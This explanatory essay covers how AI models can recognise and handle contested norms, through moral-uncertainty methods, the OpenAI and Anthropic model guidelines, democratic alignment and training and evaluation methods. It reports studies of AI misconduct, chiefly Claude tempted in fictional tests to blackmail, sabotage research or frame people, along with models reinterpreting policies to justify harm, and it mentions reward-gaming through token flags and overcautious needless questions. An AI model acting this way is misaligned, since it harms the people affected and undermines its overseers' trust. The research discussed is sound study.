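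Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids that by weighting each option's score under a reading by the credence in that reading. Tutoring gets 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the club gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.5, so the school opens the club. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). It works like calculating the expected value of a bet, except that the uncertainty is about what matters rather than what will happen.

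The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, in which each theory gets seats in proportion to its credence and imaginary delegates negotiate. Here the delegates for low marks hold 50 of 100 seats, so a straight vote would be a tie. But they would lose only one point if the club won, so they would probably support it in return for help with a later decision that mattered more to them. A parliament can therefore protect what each side cares about most, but the result depends on the bargaining rules, which someone has to write.

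A lottery picks one reading at random, with chances equal to the credences. The school would have a 50% chance of getting tutoring and a 50% chance of getting the club. Over many decisions, every reading gets picked sometimes, which may appeal to people who keep losing votes. For a single decision, a lottery seems wasteful, because there is a 50% chance that the school would pass up an option that does well on every reading.

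The last method is voting over readings, which ranks the options under each reading and then combines the rankings. It needs no scores, which helps when people can say that one option is better but not by how much, as was true of many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys. With only two options, tutoring and the club tie, because each comes first on readings with a total credence of 0.5. Suppose the school adds free breakfasts, which come last on the low-marks reading and second, ahead of tutoring, on the other two. If an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second, weighted by credence, then tutoring gets 1, the club 1.5 and breakfasts 0.5. Adding breakfasts has broken the tie in favour of the club, even though no reading ranks breakfasts first.

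All five methods need credences, which an opinion poll doesn't supply. A developer could run the same arithmetic on poll results, but a reading that 20% of the public supports isn't for that reason 20% likely to be correct. The people who hold it may also deserve an explanation or a concession even if another reading is chosen.

### Scores that have no common unit

The main objection to expected choiceworthiness is that it compares scores across theories, though a point may not mean the same in each. The head teacher's scale for marks might measure progress in exams, and her scale for income might measure relief from hardship. If one point on the scale for marks mattered as much as k points on the others, tutoring would get 5k and the club 4.5k + 4, so the school should choose tutoring if k is greater than 8. She can't work out k from the table or the credences.

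One remedy is to rescale every reading so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Tutoring then gets 1, 0 and 0, and the club gets 0, 1 and 1. Both have an expected score of 0.5, so the club's lead disappears, even though the head teacher's beliefs haven't changed. Rescaling makes a difference between 10 and 9 count as much as a difference between 8 and 0.

Absolute prohibitions cause a different problem. Someone who thinks the state may never weigh one life against another might give an act that breaks this rule a score of minus infinity. Any credence in that view, even 1%, would then outweigh everything else in the sum. Leaving the view out would avoid this but would exclude the people who hold it.

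Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, question the assumption that there is always a ranking to find. They distinguish normative uncertainty, in which a system has yet to learn something about what people want, from normative indeterminacy, in which people have no agreed standard for it to learn. More data helps with uncertainty, but when there is indeterminacy it only describes the disagreement in more detail.

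Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par when they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either. If a career in music and a career in law were exactly equal for someone, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but it might not if they were on a par. Chang was writing about one person's decisions, while Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups of people with different interests and unequal power, which in their view makes hard choices political.

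On that view, a developer who assigns a number to each option is deciding how the options compare, not discovering it. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to anticipate such decisions and involve the people affected rather than decide for them. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat dissent as useful feedback because it shows that a specification may need changing. They even argue that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety and not only a means to it.

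This goes too far as a general rule, because patients waiting for a liver need a decision more than a discussion. It is more convincing as an account of the limits of calculation. The lung score put hard-to-match patients and nearby patients on one scale, yet the committee and the federal agency still disagreed about whether shorter lists were worth extra deaths. Scores can make such a decision consistent across patients, but they don't show that everyone affected ought to accept it.

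### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI based the new version on five values: serving what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own decisions, and acting with care.

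The Spec's guidance on ambiguity combines all three responses. Mowshowitz's comparison of the new version with the old, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), reports that the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the readings where possible. It should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, adds that the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, instead of deciding silently.

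In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The cost comparison supports asking. If 2% of such changes were fraudulent and the bill were £5,000, paying without asking would lose £100 on average, far more than a minute of the user's time is worth.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), GPT should be objective by default on contested questions. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but GPT should not adopt one because it thinks they would like to hear it. So it should not read "fair" as egalitarian for one user and merit-based for another just to please them.

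The Spec is most explicit about deference. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in cases they didn't anticipate. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants, or "what future society should ...", substitutes its own judgment for theirs. GPT may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself, including those in the Spec.

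Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details illustrate this, since almost everyone would want the agent to ask. A harder case would be an official who tells GPT to equalize the share of flags that are wrong. The instruction is clear, the official means it, and only the applicants are likely to object. The Spec's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, so GPT has a reason to show the official how the other measures would treat the applicants, but the Spec doesn't clearly give them a say. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

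Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, but the version Anthropic published in January 2026 gives similar advice to the Spec's on several points. Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can take a lot of time, it should look for ways to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. If it disagrees with the people it works for, it can object or decline to help, but it should not deceive them or undermine their oversight.

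On questions that divide reasonable people, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side and by default keeps personal opinions private. The comparison explains the reticence well, but the three jobs handle disagreement differently. A mediator helps the parties reach their own settlement, a civil servant refers the matter to a minister, and a judge has to decide and give reasons that a higher court can review. If a model acts as a judge in a private conversation, there is usually no equivalent of a higher court to review its decision.

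### Who has the right to settle it

Both companies publish their rules, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) OpenAI says it hopes more people will be able to understand AI and help shape it. But the companies still decide what the rules are.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to choose an AI's norms. An "epistocratic" approach takes them from philosophical theories or experts, and a democratic one takes them from the people affected. The training method doesn't determine which approach a developer is using, since a constitution can come from a philosophy department or from a public vote. Reasonable people disagree about norms, so nobody can justify an AI's norms simply by proving them correct. Supporters of the democratic approach hope that a fair procedure can justify them instead.

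They might argue that large groups make better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and they judge independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority in the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that real voters meet the theorem's conditions, and point out that experts could hold a vote too. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, so it is little help with an underdetermined norm.

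They see more promise in the argument that an AI can coerce people by imposing values those people don't share. In their example, a personal assistant refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. They argue that this is coercion if the assistant is the only practical way to shop. If the user can easily shop in person or switch assistants, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. A society could therefore prevent much of the problem by making sure people can choose between AI systems with different norms.

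This remedy protects users better than it protects anyone else. Someone applying for benefits in Amsterdam couldn't ask a different city to score the application. Competition might make things worse for third parties, because an employer could choose the model with the most convenient definition of "fair".

The democratic approach needs rules about who votes and how to count the votes, and people can reasonably disagree about those too. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with very different values will agree on too little to guide an AI. The constitution that Anthropic drew from public votes had roughly this problem, because it tended to leave divisive questions open. Supporters of the approach must also explain how they can be sure that coercion is wrong when they are uncertain about norms in general, though they could reply that people are more certain about some norms than others.

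Experts could try to fill the gap with a rule such as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which doesn't require agreement on a single theory. But Steingrüber and Baum note that the result is only as well justified as the rule, and the rule is a weak basis for imposing a norm on people who reject it, because of the problem of comparing scores across theories.

They suggest that combining expert judgment with public participation may work best, at least in some settings. They divide the work into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring the strength of each, and combining them into a verdict. In ventilator triage, doctors can predict who will survive better than voters can, but they have no special authority on how much a patient's later years should count. A legislature could decide that after hearing from the public, including disabled people. An AI model could work out how each time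 horizon would affect patients like Walter, Nadia and Tom, so that legislators knew who would get the lowest priority under each one.

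## Training a model to recognize and handle contested norms

"Save the most lives" can be measured over several time horizons. A model can show legislators what each one would lead to only if it recognizes this ambiguity and tells them about it. Models often recognize the ambiguity but don't mention it.

### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from a public dataset, 575 of which the dataset's annotators had marked as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When Su and Cardie asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, eight of the ten identified at least 60% of the ambiguous ones. When they told the models to answer the questions instead, the models asked for clarification on only 0.2% to 4.9% of the ambiguous ones. The models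 generally asked for clarification even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

| | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

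The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than they first appear, since GPT-4o also called most of the clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but it did so at least as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones. These models would ask users many needless questions if a developer trained them to act on their own judgments of ambiguity.

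Su and Cardie blame training, which rewards responses that human raters find helpful. If raters prefer direct answers, a model learns not to express doubt. The study didn't test this explanation, and the instruction to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking questions. All ten models are well behind current ones.

The dataset covers missing facts, such as which film the user means. Existing tests on contested values measure something else. Sauter and Schirmer, who found that vivid details shift models' moral choices, used dilemmas selected for their ambiguity. Without the added details, 19 of their 22 models leaned towards obeying the moral rule at stake, and newer models mostly leaned further that way. But each model had to pick one of two actions, just as visitors to the Moral Machine had no way to answer that a feature should not count.

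*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses 115,000 pairs of prompts that frame opposite sides of public controversies, and scores models on whether they express similar views under both framings. A model that always took the same side would score well, but so might one that always explained both sides, so you can't tell from the score whether users learned that a dispute existed.

### Rewarding a question by the answers it leads to

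Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also blame the way developers collect ratings. Raters usually compare single responses, and a clarifying question tends to lose to a confident guess because it doesn't yet answer the user. Their method scores a question by the conversation turns that follow it.

Suppose five people ask who played Annie, and three mean the 1982 film while two mean the 2014 one. The training works as follows.

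1. The model proposes a direct answer and several clarifying questions.
2. A second model plays each of the five users and replies to each question according to the film that user had in mind.
3. A third model uses the reply to give a final answer.
4. Each of the original proposals gets a score, the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring proposals more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

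Naming the 1982 actress satisfies three users out of five. Asking "Which version?" satisfies all five if the model can answer for either version. If it can't answer for the 2014 version, asking satisfies only three, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for asking a question when it couldn't use the reply.

The researchers trained three small open models this way. They measured the overlap between the models' answers and the answers users wanted, on a scale of 0 to 100. Models that always asked a question scored 4 to 6 points higher than models trained on ordinary ratings. Llama 2, for example, scored 33 instead of 28.

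Another version could choose between asking and answering. Its choices matched human judgments of ambiguity only 54% of the time, barely better than the 52% expected from random choices. It was better at recognizing when a direct answer would do (62% against 55%). So the reward mostly taught the model when a question was worth asking, which is closer to the cost comparison for Ben's spreadsheet than to detecting ambiguity.

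The method is designed for cases where facts are missing. It assumes that each user has a right answer in mind and can identify it. When an official asks for a fair screening rule, the score doesn't include the applicants' preferences. A developer could simulate the applicants too, but they would want different rules, and counting how many of them each rule satisfies amounts to a majority vote.

### Keeping the raters' disagreement

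Developers often reduce several people's ratings to one majority label before training starts, which removes the evidence that a norm is contested. Gordon, Patel and colleagues kept the individual ratings in *Jury Learning* (2022). In their data, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, with five people rating each comment. The raters disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all.

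The model predicts how each rater would score a new comment, using the text, the person's earlier ratings, and traits such as age, gender and politics. Training minimizes the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Whoever deploys the model then specifies the jury's makeup, such as six women and six men. The software draws many such juries from the raters, predicts every vote, and reports the median jury's verdict.

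On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions missed individual ratings by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

Jury learning addresses disagreement about values, since someone who finds a joke harmless isn't necessarily missing a fact. It turns the dispute into one about who should sit on the jury, which people can at least see. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Flagging that change would be informative, because a moderator could learn, for example, that a comment stays up unless two more jurors are over 65. But the system still produces one verdict, and users whose comments disappear won't know that the jury split seven to five unless someone tells them.

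Often nobody has recorded who the raters were or what they cared about. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose the information is a small nuisance to the 80% of users with high incomes, worth −1 to each, and a great help to the other 20%, worth +20 to each. Its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so showing it does more good than harm. But the developer records only which response each user preferred, and 80% prefer the one without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

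Their alternative gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. The range has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the predicted chance that people prefer response a to response b is

P(a over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Training picks the means and spreads that make the recorded preferences most likely. If two responses have means of 6 and 5 and spreads of 0.5, the first should win 92% of the time. If the spreads are 3, it should win only 59% of the time. A response that loses to poor alternatives almost as often as to good ones will get a wide spread.

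The researchers tested this on ratings from two sets of comparisons, one about which response was more helpful and the other about which was less harmful. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% for the two combined. The method had detected that the combined data mixed two standards without being given that information.

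However, it can't show whether conflicting values, careless raters or missing facts widened the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always work out from such comparisons which response has the highest average value, so even with unlimited data, a model might not learn to include the Pell Grant information.

They then had the model judge each response by nearly the worst score in that response's range. When prompts were designed to trick the model, it preferred a harmful response 13% of the time, down from 25% with ordinary training. That caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but for a contested norm it would favour whatever answer nobody strongly dislikes, which is often a vague one.

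### Explaining the reasons for a rule

Developers can also train a model on documents that explain its specification. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add this step after a model's general training and before it learns from examples of good behaviour. In one experiment, one copy of a model read documents that attributed a taste in cheese to a liking for affordable things, while a second copy read documents that attributed the same taste to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

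The conversations were compatible with both values, just as people can agree that endangered species should be protected but have different reasons. The documents determined which value the model learned. Li and colleagues also compared three specifications that contained the same five rules. When they trained one model on the bare rules, it reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons reduced it to 2%. For a second model, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

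Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting such temptations cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good reasoning about values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well.

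Both studies measured misconduct, not whether the model flags contested norms. The training helps a model learn a missing fact, what its developer meant, but the developer's reading may be only one of several that the public holds. The documents could instead explain why people disagree about a norm, who has standing to settle it, and what the model should do in the meantime. This seems worth trying, since training on advice about dilemmas improved Claude's behaviour in quite different situations.

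### Learning from decided cases

A written rule can leave a case open even when the body responsible for it has already decided similar ones. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, had people and language models make decisions using past cases instead of written guidelines. For example, someone deciding whether to remove a comment from a Reddit community sees similar comments and their outcomes, marks the relevant ones, and follows what was decided in them. The method requires no training. It matched the group's own judgments more often than written guidelines did in four of the five groups tested, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The gains were significant only when the chosen precedents were binding.

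*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason from examples of correct and incorrect behaviour, and reports fewer harmful responses and fewer refusals of harmless requests. In *Case as Judge* (2026), a content moderation system stores each case with its decision, the reasons, and how similar a new case must be for the precedent to count. Moderators can change the policy by editing cases, without retraining the model. This suits contested norms because a council that changes its mind can replace its old decisions.

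Precedents address disagreement about values by recording which side won. A 51 to 49 vote to remove a comment produces the same label as a unanimous vote, unless someone also records the dissent. Caputo points out that past cases may support several rules equally well, in which case a judge has to choose among them by appealing to justice, policy or principle. This is a reason for a model in the same position to flag the choice.

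Models may also use precedents badly. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models requests that were close calls under a written policy, along with three similar cases for each request. In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered amenities that didn't work but not minor inconveniences.

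Changing the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 28 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not tend to follow the recorded decisions. This was sensible in the experiment, where the written policy was supposed to decide, but such models might also ignore precedents that an institution intended to be binding.

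Cases without labels also influenced the models. All six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve the close call after seeing cases that clearly deserved approval than after seeing cases that clearly deserved denial. Ten minutes of hot water probably seems a minor inconvenience next to a stay with no water at all. Whoever selects the precedents can therefore influence a contested decision without recording any view about it.

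### A reward for flagging

None of these methods directly rewards a model for telling people that a norm is contested. A developer could add such a reward, but it would have to distinguish three kinds of cases. Suppose Ben again asks for a fair split of the heating bill.

- In the settled case, he attaches the flatmates' written agreement to pay equal shares.
- In the case with a missing fact, they have agreed to pay by days at home, but Ben hasn't said who was away.
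- In the contested case, they have never agreed on what "fairly" means.

The model can answer, ask Ben a question, or flag the readings and what each person would pay under them. The first three columns of the table show invented ratings from users like Ben. The last two show the reward for a flag after the developer adds 4 points to every flag, then subtracts 6 from any flag in a case that isn't contested.

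| | Answer | Ask Ben | Flag | Flag with bonus | Flag with bonus and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 10 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Missing fact | 5 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Contested | 7 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

With ratings alone, the model learns to answer the contested case without comment, because Ben likes getting a finished spreadsheet. With the flat bonus, flagging earns the most in every row, so the model learns to flag everything. With the penalty, the model does best by answering the settled case, asking Ben for the missing days, and flagging the contested case.

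The model's classification of a case as contested or settled won't always be certain. Let c be the chance that the case is contested. Flagging instead of answering gains 3 points if the case is contested and loses 4 if it is settled, so flagging has the higher expected score when 3c > 4(1 − c), or when c is above 57%. With a penalty of 3 instead of 6, flagging a settled case would lose only 1 point, and flagging would be better when c is above 25%.

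The penalty is therefore a weight that someone has to choose. A smaller penalty makes sense for a transplant score than for a restaurant recommendation, because a missed flag could mean a patient doesn't get an organ.

If a company's staff label the training cases and all take "fairly" to mean equal shares, they will label the contested case as settled, and the penalty will teach the model not to flag it. The labels should come from people with different stakes, and a system like Gordon and colleagues' could help find the requests that divide them. A developer could also rewrite a rule until judge models agree on it, as He and colleagues did, but the model might then detect no disagreement to flag.

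### How flagging can still go wrong

A model rewarded for flagging contested norms may learn to write the minimum that counts as a flag, such as "fairness means different things to different people". A developer can discourage this by rewarding only flags that give the result of each reading of the norm.

A model might also mention that there are several ways to split the bill, then fill in the spreadsheet according to use without saying which way it chose. Su and Cardie's test would count a response as asking for clarification even if it also gave an answer. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a test of whether a model flags a contested norm has to check whether it said which interpretation it used.

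One-sided lists are harder to detect. A model could describe equal shares as "everyone pays the same" and payment by use as "penalizing people who work from home". Both descriptions are accurate, but Ben would object to the second. According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), the model may not be able to write a more balanced list.

Researchers studied post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves after its general training. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, for example one that put the individual first and one that put the group first. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side. The copies soon chose that side almost every time, even on topics that the training hadn't covered. With more training, the copies also became worse at answering from the other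 side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer that side would give, not because they refused.

A small imbalance in the ratings can start this process. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of the better-rated side by at least exp(βΔ), where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the two sides and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards higher rewards. If Δ is 0.1 and β is 50, the odds grow at least 148-fold, and a model that was evenly split favours that side more than 99% of the time.

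Dierking and colleagues partly reversed the damage by training Llama 3.1 to identify which side each answer belonged to. Its accuracy rose from near zero to over 90%, and so did its ability to answer from either side, while it largely kept its trained preference. The two tasks used similar wording, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a developer can give a model a default reading without making it unable to describe the others. Real post-training combines many goals, so the loss may be smaller than in these deliberately one-sided experiments.

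They also tried setting a target for how often each perspective should appear and penalizing the model for departing from it. In early tests, this moved the model's answers closer to the target. But a model could meet a 50/50 target by giving Ana one side and Ben the other, and neither would learn that there was a choice.

### What a good evaluation would measure

An evaluation needs settled cases as well as contested ones. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes 150 cases of conflicting policies, and the right answer to every one is that it needs review. A model that sent everything to review would get a perfect score on these cases, and the paper acknowledges that they are less useful for telling decisions apart.

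Matched pairs would be a better test. The evaluator gives the model Ben's request twice, once with the written agreement and once without. A model that reacts only to the word "fair" will flag both. Other pairs should contain no obviously moral word. For example, one pair could ask the model to rank liver patients by benefit over five years, with and without a record of who chose the five-year period.

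The evaluator can then report the share of settled cases the model flags and the share of contested cases it misses. Interpreting these error rates requires knowing how common contested cases are, as it did with Amsterdam's flags. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are contested, and a model flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It raises 45 useful flags and 95 needless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags waste the user's time. For most of its flags to be useful, it would have to flag fewer than 5% of the settled cases.

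To find contested cases, evaluators could start with the thousands of contradictions and ambiguities that Zhang and colleagues found when they stress-tested OpenAI's specification. They could also look for requests that a model decides inconsistently, as Yao and colleagues did. When three people checked 40 of those requests, they found the policy didn't directly decide 35. But a model's inconsistency doesn't show that people disagree, so evaluators still have to ask people with different interests.

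The model should also flag the same case however the user words it. If a contested request is worded five ways and the model independently flags each version 80% of the time, it will flag all five only about a third of the time. The evaluator should also vary who is asking, because Ben and Ana ought to get the same list of readings. To test this, the evaluator could adapt Gupta and colleagues' paired prompts, comparing the lists instead of the model's opinions.

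The test should include kinds of choices that the model never saw in training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on situations much like those in their test improved its score but not its general behavior. Similarly, a model trained to flag choices of fairness measure could pass a test on those and still overlook a choice of time horizon or order of steps.

To check for one-sided lists, the evaluator can show each description to people who hold the reading it describes and ask whether they accept it as their view. The lowest acceptance rate matters more than the average. If 95% of one group, 90% of another and 40% of a third accept their descriptions, the average is 75%, but the list misrepresents the third group.

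The evaluator should also ask people what the list leaves out, such as the option of not scoring anyone.
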